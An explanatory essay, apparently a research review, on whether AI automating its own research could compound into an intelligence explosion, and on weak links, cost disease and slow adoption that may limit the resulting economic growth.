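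The economic loop may start working before AI visibly affects national output. Cunningham and colleagues point out that "output" in this kind of economic model can be a single company's revenue. Better AI models bring in more revenue, which buys more chips, which are used to make better AI models. They think this is plainly happening already. But AI companies pay for most of their computing with investors' money rather than revenue, so for now the loop depends heavily on investors' expectations. If those expectations fell, the loop could weaken quickly, even if the technology kept improving.

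### Estimates for AI software

The software loop gets most of the attention because it could run without new factories. The table lists the estimates that Tadepalli collected and his own. Eth and Davidson (2025) and Davidson and Houlden (2025) produced theirs for Forethought. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) studied computer chess, and Ho and Whitfill (2025) studied language models and computer vision for Epoch AI.

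| Estimate | Field | Doublings of efficiency per doubling of research effort | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of software | no central figure | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
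| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central figures are slightly above 1, and most of the ranges include values on both sides of it. These figures are much higher than the 0.37 for the American economy. This gives some support to the view that AI research could compound where research in general wouldn't, but the figures are too close to 1 for a confident forecast either way.

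The estimates are fragile because each is a ratio of two uncertain growth rates. Tadepalli divides the growth in the efficiency of running AI at a fixed level of performance by the growth in research staff. His baseline for efficiency growth is 0.92 a year in natural logarithms, which means a given amount of computing does about 2.5 times as much each year. Research staff grows at 0.86 a year, or about 2.4 times, so the ratio is 1.07.

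The largest doubt about the numerator is whether efficiency would keep improving if companies stopped adding computers. Gundlach and colleagues retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. According to Tadepalli, they accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, made up of a factor of 2,700 from changes whose benefit depends on scale and a factor of only about 2.6 from changes whose benefit doesn't. Counting only the gains that don't depend on scale, efficiency would grow by 9% a year, and the ratio would drop to about 0.1.

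This is the most serious challenge to a software-only explosion, because the test holds computing power fixed. Cunningham and colleagues model the extreme case, in which better algorithms help only while there is enough training compute to use them. If companies stop adding compute in this model, capabilities eventually stop rising, however many good algorithms AI discovers. The feedback loop would then have to include making more chips, and would be much slower.

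The denominator, growth in staff, may be too small. AI companies have also increased their computing power, and researchers use much of it to run experiments. Some of the past gain in efficiency must be due to those experiments. Dividing the whole gain by the growth in staff would then credit people with progress that computers made possible, and overstate what more AI researchers would achieve with the same computers.

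### More researchers and better researchers

The estimates in the table also treat research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

His own model, published in October 2026, has two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing. A self-sustaining acceleration needs both to improve fast enough, and more of one can't make up for too little of the other.

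If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster, but the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, AI can take on more of the research, but the same computers have to cover more tasks, so each task gets less computing power. The number of AI researchers doesn't grow, and a fixed number of researchers can't keep technology growing exponentially when ideas get harder to find.

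No one has a full list of the tasks in AI research, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. He assumes that AI can do every task below a certain length and none above it. He calculates from the lengths of METR's 96 test tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work left to people. He uses a doubling time of 131 days and attributes 46% of the horizon's growth to better software and the rest to more computing power.

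On these figures, capability passes its test easily, with a ratio of 3.45 when it needs to be above 1. Efficiency only just passes, at 1.07. When Tadepalli varied all the inputs within plausible ranges, capability passed in 85% of the simulations, efficiency in 56%, and both in 49%. He warns that 49% isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, since he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence, which is poor.

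His more robust finding is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. Better knowledge of how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the result, compared with 24% for all the other inputs combined. An acceleration never happened in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but it happened in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

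The high score for capability is somewhat doubtful. Task length is a reasonable guide to difficulty in programming, but a good researcher may need only ten minutes to choose which experiment to run, and that may still be the last thing AI learns to do well. If AI masters long tasks before it acquires judgment, the work left to people will shrink more slowly than one would predict from METR's tasks.

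The model also omits the computing that experiments use, as Tadepalli acknowledges. This omission probably makes an acceleration look easier. Another omission makes it look harder, because the model would count AI that became better than any person at choosing research directions only as more efficient at that task.

### The 15% threshold and the 9% estimate

In a September 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI's present contribution to research is large enough to produce a self-sustaining acceleration. They use A for training efficiency, so if A doubles, a company needs half as much computing to train a model to a given level. The computing needed to train a model that matches GPT-2, released in 2019, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026.

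They divide the loop into three links, each with its own elasticity. More research effort makes training more efficient, more efficient training makes models more capable, and more capable models add to research effort. The strength of the loop is the product of the three elasticities. If the product is above 1, AI progress accelerates without outside inputs.

The first link is the ratio λ ÷ β again. The paper sets it at 1 because training efficiency has tripled each year, by one estimate, and the paper assumes that research effort has too. Each year, staff at the leading companies has grown by a factor of two to three, and the world's stock of AI chips by a factor of about 3.3.

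The second link uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score that METR also used in its study of Anthropic. Across past models, the score rises by about 4.5 points with each doubling of training compute. The link also relies on the assumption that better algorithms raise the score as much as an equivalent increase in compute.

They had almost no evidence on the third link, so they worked out how strong it would have to be. If the other two are 1 and 6.5, the third has to be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least about 15%.

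If training becomes 1% more efficient, the next model's score rises by 0.065 points. If each point makes research 15% more productive, that increase raises research productivity by about 1%, which is enough to make training another 1% more efficient. If each point adds less than 15%, each round of improvement is smaller than the one before. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so it would have passed this test if Anthropic's research had become 15% more productive when staff switched to it.

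Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual figure by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 16 points higher. When Sonnet came out, nobody had shown convincingly that AI made engineers more productive. Between the two releases, Anthropic staff reported getting about four times as much done with Claude. A fourfold gain compounded evenly over 16 points is about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). Because this is less than 15%, they conclude that AI progress probably isn't self-sustaining yet.

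Both numbers could easily be wrong. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Gain needed per point | Estimated gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 9% |
| Staff get twice as much done, instead of four times | 15% | 4% |
| All of the fourfold gain came in the last 8 points | 15% | 19% |
| Training efficiency grows 10 times a year, instead of 3 | 7% | 9% |
| Training efficiency grows 2.5 times a year | 18% | 9% |

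Two of the four changes are enough to reverse the conclusion, and both are plausible. The tenfold figure comes from a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that counts improvements at every stage of building a model. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that later points have probably mattered more than earlier ones, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over 16 points can therefore hide a recent rise above the threshold.

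Other considerations make the loop look weaker. The fourfold gain is self-reported by staff, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely too high. It also covers only the work people do, and research depends on experiments too, so research as a whole must have gained less. And research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If effort is growing that much faster and efficiency isn't, each unit of effort is producing less, and the first link is below 1.

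Another weakness of the survey figure is that staff were describing a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the gain in productivity and the gain in points don't quite match. The twelvefold gain from October's informal polls would bring the loop almost exactly to the threshold if it were spread over 16 points, but the models staff were using by then had presumably gained more than 16.

So the 9% figure is better evidence that the feedback is substantial than that it is too weak to compound. The feedback is probably below the threshold today, because the fourfold gain used to calculate that figure is almost certainly inflated. The calculation gives much less reason to think the feedback will stay below the threshold.

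This is consistent with the 49% from the October paper, because Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the latest models add enough to research now, while Tadepalli asks whether progress would eventually accelerate if AI kept taking over research tasks at its recent pace. AI's contribution could be too small today and still become large enough as it takes over more tasks.

Passing the test might also bring only a burst of progress, because the improvements that are easy for AI to make may be limited in size. If the code that runs on the chips is 50% efficient, for example, making it perfect can only double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves one part of training and further progress then depends on the other parts. They also think the first acceleration is likely to be narrow, with rapid gains on problems whose answers are easy to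 check and slower progress elsewhere.

### Acceleration without a singularity

If λ is greater than β, the equation's solution accelerates and reaches infinity on a particular date. In an August 2026 paper, Ord shows that reaching infinity depends on assuming that every improvement feeds back immediately. In practice, a company has to design, train and test a model before the model can help with the next one, and Ord calls the time this takes the generation time.

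A microphone placed too close to its own loudspeaker produces a howl by a similar process. The sound gets louder in steps, because each increase has to travel from the speaker back to the microphone. At 30 metres, each step lasts about a tenth of a second. That is too short to notice, so a smooth curve describes the growth well enough, but the steps in AI research can last for months.

If the generation time has a minimum, only a finite number of generations fit before any given date. Each adds a finite improvement, so the total stays finite, however large the improvements become. Growth can still be superexponential, with each generation adding a larger percentage than the last. The total can reach infinity by a given date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough.

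In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a toy model in which automated research compounds. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI researchers running on those computers do the work that produces the doubling. After the first doubling they work twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and computing speed becomes infinite after four years. For this to happen, engineers would have to design and manufacture new chips in days, then in seconds.

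Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to approach zero. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. Designing a better way to train a model takes months. AI can rewrite the software that surrounds a model in seconds, but the gains from that alone would soon run out.

He suggests a more plausible course. Progress starts out exponential, at the speed of human research. As AI takes over, the generation time falls and growth accelerates. Once the generation time can't fall any further, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, and it levels off as AI approaches some limit. The condition λ > β still helps to predict an acceleration in the second stage, but it doesn't show how far it would go.

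Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects AI capabilities to become infinite. The singularity in Davidson and colleagues' simulation is therefore best read as a sign that growth would become very rapid within six years under their assumptions, not as a prediction of the state of the economy in year six.

Whether growth counts as superexponential can also depend on the measure chosen. Ord points out that chess ratings are logarithms of playing strength, so programs that some papers describe as improving only linearly have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a given opponent. The calculations based on efficiency avoid some of this problem because computing power has natural units, but they leave out improvements in intelligence that aren't equivalent to having more copies of the same researcher.

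Accelerating AI progress is therefore not enough to show that growth is hyperbolic. Ord shows that if some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, it would never reach infinity, even if the growth rate kept rising at that pace indefinitely. Many people would nonetheless take those figures as the beginning of hyperbolic growth. Working out how far the acceleration could go requires knowing how long each generation of models takes to build, and whether that time is still falling. Ord suggests that governments could require the leading companies to report these build times.

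## Finding the slow steps that would limit automated research

A weak link is a necessary step that improves slowly and so limits the whole process, however fast the other steps become. One example is the months a company needs to build each new AI model. Weak links are the main reason many growth economists expect AI to have modest effects for decades. These economists can accept that AI will become extraordinarily good at most research tasks, because in their models progress then depends on the remaining tasks.

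### A ten-month project

Suppose a team does a research project in ten steps, one after another, and each takes a month. If AI does five of them instantly, the project takes five months, so the team works twice as fast. If AI does nine of them instantly, the project takes one month, so the team works ten times as fast. The team can't go any faster until AI does the tenth step too.

Automating the last few steps makes the most difference. Automating the first five doubles the team's speed, while automating the ninth alone takes it from five times the original speed to ten. Making the AI better at steps it already does helps much less. If AI did five steps ten times as fast rather than instantly, the project would take five and a half months instead of five, so the team would already have most of the possible gain from speeding up those steps. Two forecasters who agree about nine-tenths of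 research can therefore still disagree enormously about growth because they disagree about the remaining tenth.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. Formally, it is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs used when their relative price changes by 1%. At zero, the inputs must be used in fixed proportions, just as a bicycle needs two wheels however cheap frames become. At 1 or above, enough of one input can make up for any shortage of the other.

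The ten-month project has an elasticity of one half. If half of the equally important steps become infinitely fast and the rest don't change, output at most doubles. If 90% do, it rises at most tenfold, and if all of them do, this limit disappears. The general formula, with σ (sigma) for the elasticity, is

highest possible gain = (1 ÷ share of steps that don't change)^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

| Steps that become infinitely fast | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
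|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 99% | 7 times | 100 times | 1,000,000 times |
| 100% | no limit | no limit | no limit |

### Cost disease in production and in research

In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while slower ones, such as many services, take up more of it. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. When food gets cheaper, people don't eat much more of it, so they spend more on things that are still expensive. The economy's growth then depends increasingly on the slow industries.

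Aghion, Jones and Jones applied this observation to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a chapter first circulated in 2017. They argue that growth may depend less on what people do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve." The fastest computer of 2016 did about 180 billion times as many calculations a second as the Colossus machine of 1943, yet economic growth did not accelerate. Power stations improved only modestly over the same period, and physics limits how much of their heat they can turn into electricity.

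In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, until people do almost none. Growth nonetheless settles at an ordinary, steady rate, and workers still earn about two-thirds of all income because the few tasks they do are essential and expensive.

They then apply the same reasoning to research. If ideas get harder to find, automating some research tasks and then stopping raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate, because researchers become the scarce input and progress again depends on how fast their number grows.

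If automation continues, the faster growth lasts. In the example with λ at 1 and β at 2, technology grows 2% a year when the number of researchers grows 4%. If machines also take over 2% of the remaining research tasks each year, with an elasticity of one half, each remaining task gets about 2% more researchers, and 2% fewer slow tasks slow down the rest. Together, these effects raise the growth of effective research effort from 4% to about 8% a year, so technology grows 4% a year instead of 2%.

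These results depend on an elasticity below 1. Aghion and colleagues show that if it were exactly 1, growth could explode with only part of the work automated. If it were above 1, ordinary investment in machines would make growth explode even with no further automation. No such explosion has happened, which is a good reason to think the elasticity is below 1.

Full automation would not remove every bottleneck. Ideas could still get harder to find, and some physical processes might be hard to improve. Weak incentives could also limit research. In one model, each invention replaces the one before it, and people have to complete the work that machines begin. If inventions followed one another almost instantly, each would make money so briefly that companies would have no reason to pay for the human part of the work.

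### How much of a field's research AI can do

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, asks how much faster a field would progress with AI on the same budget. In his model, the speedup depends on the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

He bases his estimate of the bottlenecks' strength mainly on a 2019 study he did with Mohammad Ahmadpoor of hundreds of scientific and technical fields. The results imply an elasticity of about one half in the median field and below 1 in every field. But the study measured how the people on a team combine, so applying it to people and machines is an extrapolation. Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much a faster component speeds up a whole system, also implies an elasticity of about one half.

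People account for about two-thirds of research spending, and equipment, buildings and materials account for the rest. The table gives the largest possible increase in a field's rate of progress if AI became infinitely productive, assuming an elasticity of one half.

| What becomes infinitely productive | Largest initial speed-up |
|---|---|
| Half of the work that machines and materials do now | 1.44 times |
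| All of the work that machines and materials do now | 2.25 times |
| All of that, plus 25% of the tasks people do | 4 times |
| All of that, plus 90% of the tasks people do | 225 times |

These limits are higher than in the ten-month project because laboratories can move money to the work that remains. In the 2.25 case, removing a third of the work from the bottleneck speeds up progress by a factor of 1.5 (1 ÷ ⅔). Spending the whole budget on the remaining two-thirds then gives another factor of 1.5.

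The second factor applies only if money makes the remaining steps faster. A company testing a drug can pay more hospitals to recruit patients, but it can't pay to learn after one year how those patients will be doing after five. When the slow step is waiting for results, the limit is closer to 1.5 than to 2.25.

Jones counts AI as transformative if it makes progress ten times as fast. With an elasticity of one half, this is impossible until AI takes over about half of the research tasks that people do now, however productive it is at those tasks. If it takes over 60% of them, machines have to become about a hundred times as productive as they are today, but if it takes over 80%, about ten times is enough. So the share of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described powerful AI as a country of geniuses in a data centre. On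 this calculation, those geniuses wouldn't transform a field in which computers could do less than half of the researchers' work.

### Where research might get stuck

Jones expects AI to speed up research much more in some fields than in others. A superintelligent machine could multiply progress many times over in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking. But progress in drug development and particle physics might speed up only modestly, because experiments are a large part of the work.

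For example, to develop a new cancer drug, researchers identify a mutation that drives the cancer, work out the structure and function of the protein involved, and look for a compound that disrupts it without too many side effects. They then test the compound in cells, animals and people. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, made it radically faster to work out a protein's structure. Jones thinks it hasn't sped up drug design as a whole very much, because the other steps remain.

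Clinical trials are probably the hardest of those steps to shorten. A trial has to run for at least two years to detect a side effect that takes two years to appear. But Jones doesn't estimate how much of the total time trials take, and AI could help without shortening them if it chose better compounds, because fewer trials would fail.

Laboratory equipment limits other fields in a similar way. The 225-fold speed-up in the table requires every telescope, centrifuge and particle accelerator to become infinitely productive along with the AI. If half of the work done by machines and materials stayed as it is, the same formula would limit the speed-up to about 18-fold. New instruments can also create work for people. The economist Bronwyn Hall, who discussed Jones's paper, pointed out that computers radically improved key tasks in particle physics, yet people still do a large share of the important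 work.

In AI research, experiments are mostly training runs, so the corresponding bottleneck is computing power. In the retraining study by Gundlach and colleagues, most past efficiency gains came from changes that help only at larger scale, which is direct evidence of this bottleneck. But money can buy chips, so this limit rises as fast as manufacturers can build them.

Data can also be slow to get. An economist who wants to use American administrative records has to get the Census Bureau's approval, work through a secure data centre, and then pass a disclosure review. AI can write the statistical code in minutes, but that doesn't speed up the approval. This is only an example, and nobody has shown how much such delays slow research overall.

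Charles Jones emphasises judgement in his survey essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). He writes that computers invert matrices at enormous speed, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. The rejection of both AI-produced results in the test by Kirgis and colleagues supports him. But Anthropic's models got noticeably better within a few months at proposing the next step in a research session. Judgement therefore looks like a weaker basis for a long-range forecast than clinical trials do, because patients' bodies aren't responding any faster.

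### Simulating the next fifty years

The most detailed growth forecast based on weak links comes from *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), by the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti. They estimate how much past growth came from automation, then use the results to simulate future growth.

No official statistic measures what share of the economy's tasks machines do, so they had OpenAI's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one by various dates. By this estimate, the automated share across American private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. On average, machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year.

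They set the elasticity at 0.3, partly based on the history of spending on computers. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of business income that goes to computers and other information technology fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. As computing got cheaper, people used far more of it, but not enough more to keep its share of spending from falling, which is what we would expect if the elasticity is below 1.

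They estimate from these figures that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, productivity growth since then would have been at least 87% lower. Better machines for the tasks already automated would have added little, because the tasks people still did would have limited production.

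The Deep Research estimates are a fragile basis for this. If the true rate of automation was half the estimated rate, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement heroic and plan to repeat it many times to check its consistency.

Before simulating the future, they calculate how much output would rise if AI did some existing work perfectly and instantly. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so with an elasticity of 0.3, infinitely productive software would raise output by less than 1%. If AI did half of all paid work, which makes up about a third of the economy, output would rise by a little under a fifth at the same elasticity, and would more than triple at an elasticity of 0.75.

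The full simulation includes a feedback loop. More output pays for more research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks. The simulation also assumes that ideas get harder to find, with λ = 1 and β = 3. Jones and Tonetti run the simulation in two ways.

In the first, AI continues the pattern of automation since 1950. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been with steady growth.

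In the second version, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and reaches 9.6% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless people always have to do some of the essential tasks. Growth starts at twice the actual rate, so this version is better read as an extreme case than as a description of the 2020s.

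Each version has three possible endings, in which machines eventually do everything, never do the last 3% of tasks, or get ever closer to doing everything. In the slower version, the three paths are almost indistinguishable for 75 years. After that, growth explodes if machines do everything, so steady growth over the coming decades wouldn't rule out a later explosion. If machines never do the last 3%, growth falls towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve at their own tasks. Jones and Tonetti chose that figure by introspection.

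The slower version is also closer to explosive growth than you would expect from its growth rates. Jones and Tonetti calculate the strength of the whole feedback loop, and growth accelerates without limit if that strength is above 1. It is 0.95 in the slower version and 2.06 in the faster one. If machines get ever closer to doing everything, growth in the slower version rises extremely slowly toward 19% a year.

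In his survey, Charles Jones likewise concludes that growth will speed up only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. He also warns that weak links could bring the dangers of AI forward while delaying the benefits, since an attacker needs to break only one of them. The managing editor of the journal that published the survey summarises it in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). A desktop computer today is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive.

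Jones completed the survey before joining Anthropic in mid-2026, on leave from Stanford. He also helped write the simulations and, with Benjamin Jones, the 2017 chapter. A forecaster should therefore treat these works as one line of research, not as four independent findings.

### Replies from people who expect faster growth

Dominic Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that nothing in Jones and Tonetti's model is specific to AI, and that a growth economist would have recognised its parts ten years ago. He thinks the model is a reasonable way to measure past automation but is unlikely to change the minds of people who expect AI to transform growth. He was responding to an earlier draft, but the equations he criticises are still in the later one.

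Coey's first objection is that new ideas in the model improve machines at every task according to a fixed pattern, but companies have strong reasons to aim research at whatever is holding them back. That's true, but they had the same reasons in the past. Jones and Tonetti themselves assume that businesses tend to automate expensive work first, so the historical rate already includes some of this effect. The objection changes the forecast only if AI makes the hardest tasks easier to tackle than they used to be.

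He also points out that the model has no separate loop in which AI improves AI. Jones and Tonetti treat research as something the economy buys with its general output, so automating research and automating everything else are a single process. If AI took over AI research decades before it could rewire a house, their model would not capture that gap. This omission is serious for forecasts of AI progress but matters less for forecasts of total output, which would still depend on the work AI could not yet do.

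Coey also doubts that the difficulty of finding ideas will stay the same. AI could help scientists combine earlier work, which would lower β, and explore possibilities more efficiently, which would raise λ. He acknowledges that his evidence so far is anecdotal.

He also suggests adding to the model a stock of digital workers that could grow as fast as companies invest in it. These workers would remove a weak link only if they could do the tasks that machines currently can't.

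His last and stronger point is that the model has either a person or a machine do each task, so better machines never make people better at their own work. In practice, many people use AI while doing a task themselves. If this made people 5% better each year, instead of 0.5%, at the last tasks left to them, the economy would eventually grow by 5% a year even if it never automated those tasks.

*Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a post by the blogger Bayesian Investor, who heard Charles Jones speak, gives a different reply. The post quotes growth of 13% by 2040 in the fastest scenario, compared with 9.6% in the March draft, so the numbers evidently changed between versions. The blogger expects growth of at least 30%.

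Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people will probably keep doing for several decades, such as looking after a confused patient with dementia through the night, running a kindergarten class or rewiring a renovated building. The blogger expects general-purpose robots to arrive around 2030, so that by about then AI will outperform people at any such task that growth requires. The blogger argues that the elasticity will stop mattering once people are no longer the weak link.

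That last step goes too far. As Aghion and colleagues showed, an economy can have weak links that aren't human, and the blogger also expects limits such as energy supply to remain. The prediction about robots rests mainly on AI's progress on computer tasks and some early results in robot dexterity. But the blogger is right that the model's historical data, which end between 2017 and 2023, can't show a change that began later.

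### How fast the last tasks go

Both sides accept that slow tasks hold back fast ones. Davidson and colleagues set bottlenecks aside in their model of automated AI research, but argue that they wouldn't prevent explosive growth if AI took over further tasks fast enough, because each newly automated task raises the limit on output. With an elasticity of one half, if the share of work that machines can't do halves every year, that limit doubles every year.

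The two sides make different assumptions about how quickly machines will take over the last essential tasks, and whether they will ever take over all of them. In Jones and Tonetti's equations, if workers' share of income is stable and companies build machines fast enough, 30% annual growth from automation requires machines to take over about 17% of the remaining tasks every year, ten times the historical rate of 1.7%. The elasticity makes less difference within the range they test. The required rate is about 21% if the elasticity is 0.1, and 12% if it is 0.5.

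Estimates based on recent AI systems can be far above 17%. Tadepalli's estimates, based on METR's time horizon, imply that AI would take over more than 90% of the remaining tasks in AI research within a year. His figures come from a set of test tasks, while Jones and Tonetti's cover all of American business since 1950. Neither group of figures measures how fast AI is taking over the slowest steps in a field such as medicine, where people still have to recruit patients and wait for results.

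## Following research gains into the wider economy

A new battery design adds nothing to gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year, until a company makes the battery and people buy it. So even if AI made every step of research faster, growth would depend on how quickly businesses could use the results. In the past, businesses took decades to adopt even technologies that were obviously useful.

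### From power station to factory floor

The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity didn't pass steam as the main source of horsepower in the American economy until 1920. Electricity's largest effects on productivity took 40 years to appear, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*

The delay came mostly from the factories, because the larger gains from electric motors depended on new layouts. Owners of steam-powered factories had built compact buildings, often several storeys high, and placed machines where the engine's drive shaft could reach them, even if workers then had to move materials back and forth. The cheapest way to switch to electricity was to replace the engine with one large motor and keep the old layout.

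To change the layout, owners had to give each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, all on one floor, and stop one without stopping the rest. But this usually required a new building, and an owner whose steam-driven mill still ran well had little reason to abandon it. If factories last 40 years and owners electrify only when replacing them, one factory in forty changes each year, however good the motors are.

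Computers followed a similar course. The microprocessor went on sale in 1971, but companies sold only 20 million personal computers in 1990, and the effect on productivity didn't show up until the mid-1990s. An office that gave its typists word processors but kept its paper forms and chain of approvals was like a factory with one big motor. Electric lighting and personal computers also spread slowly in homes, each taking about 30 years to reach half of American households.

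Steam was also slow to raise productivity. Inference Magazine estimates that in the mid-nineteenth century it added 0.2% a year to productivity for 20 years, then 0.38% a year for another 20. The total is about 12% over four decades.

In *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, Krugman (2026) accepts electrification as a good precedent for a delayed payoff but thinks two other episodes deserve equal weight. The gains from information technology faded after only about ten years, and the productivity boom after the Second World War didn't come from radical new technology. So a forecast of a delayed AI boom also needs an estimate of how long the boom will last.

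### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this history to AI in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They use "normal" to mean that people and institutions will set the pace of AI's effects, as they did with other normal technologies such as electricity and the internet, not that AI is unimportant.

In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan divides the process into stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, some people start using the products, and organisations then change how they work. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden improvement in AI models speeds up only the first. He argues that development also depends on use, because AI has learned what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing, which can happen only as fast as people let it do real work. Self-driving cars took decades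 partly for this reason.

The slides use survey data from 2024 to calculate generative AI's effect on labour productivity. About 40% of American adults used it, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours, which would raise labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. These figures imply that people got about a quarter more done in each hour they used it. This is a level effect, which would grow if people used AI for more of their work or got more out of each hour of use. The calculation shows why a very popular product could barely affect GDP in 2024, but it is of little use for predicting its effect in 2030.

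Narayanan and Kapoor's companion piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, adds that nobody can predict a technology's effects from its capabilities alone, because the effects also depend on how people respond. AI has not manipulated elections, though many people expected it to, and few predicted that so many users would treat chatbots as companions. Even a forecaster who knew exactly how good AI models will be in 2030 would not know how much they will add to output.

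Even critics accept parts of this argument. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, agrees that benchmarks can be a poor guide to usefulness and that AI will spread slowly where mistakes are dangerous. It objects that AI could change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. That could be true even if the change took fifty years, so the objection isn't about the speed of growth.

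### Five conditions for double-digit growth

The economists Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas say in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026) that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening and will continue. They still think growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in advanced economies within 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline, but stress that it isn't a forecast and that the uncertainty is enormous.

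They recommend estimating how much richer people will be in 15 years, then converting the answer into an annual growth rate. Someone who thinks people will be twice as rich expects growth of 4.7% a year, since growing at that rate for 15 years roughly doubles income. The table shows the same conversion for other rates.

| Growth per year | After 15 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3 times as rich | 1.8 times |
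| 4.7% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 16.6% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 51 times | about 2,600 times |

If growth starts slowly, it has to be faster later for average income to double in 15 years. If it stayed at 2% for the first five years, it would have to average 6.1% over the next ten.

Asking whether people could plausibly be as rich in 15 years as a forecast implies is a good way to catch careless forecasts, but it isn't evidence about AI. People's sense of what is plausible comes from living with 2% growth, and the question is whether that experience still applies.

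Moll and Imas agree that standard growth theory allows double-digit growth. They can produce it with an undergraduate textbook model by letting machines replace workers. But they argue that it would happen in practice only if five assumptions all held.

The assumption that automation is fast and covers the whole economy is the one that the history of electricity challenges most directly. The economist Luis Garicano gives another reason to doubt it in Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, arguing that automating most of a job's tasks doesn't necessarily remove the job. According to notes from Princeton BCF on one of his talks, most careers are in a "messy middle", where thinking is bundled with physical work and dealing with people.

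**People keep spending heavily on what machines produce.** Moll and Imas list things that could draw spending elsewhere, such as messy jobs, scarce physical inputs, and goods people value because of the person who provides them. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects a growing share of spending to go to this last group, which he calls the relational sector. He compares the shift to the one that moved 40% of American workers off farms. This would be another case of Baumol's cost disease, which holds back growth when the elasticity of substitution is low.

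**Someone buys the output, and companies invest to produce it.** In *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, a Bank for International Settlements working paper, Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) describes one way this could fail. Very large-scale automation would raise the share of output that goes into investment and leave a smaller share for consumers. AI companies might then earn too little from consumers to justify further innovation. This is a theoretical possibility, and it would matter most once automation was already extensive.

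**AI doesn't cause cyber incidents that destroy a lot of economic value.** A single attack that cost 5% of a year's output would be a disaster, but growth would be unusually high the following year if the economy recovered. To hold growth down for a decade, attacks would have to keep happening or frighten companies into using less AI.

**Technology improves explosively because AI automates research.** This depends on whether automated research compounds and how quickly AI takes over its slowest steps.

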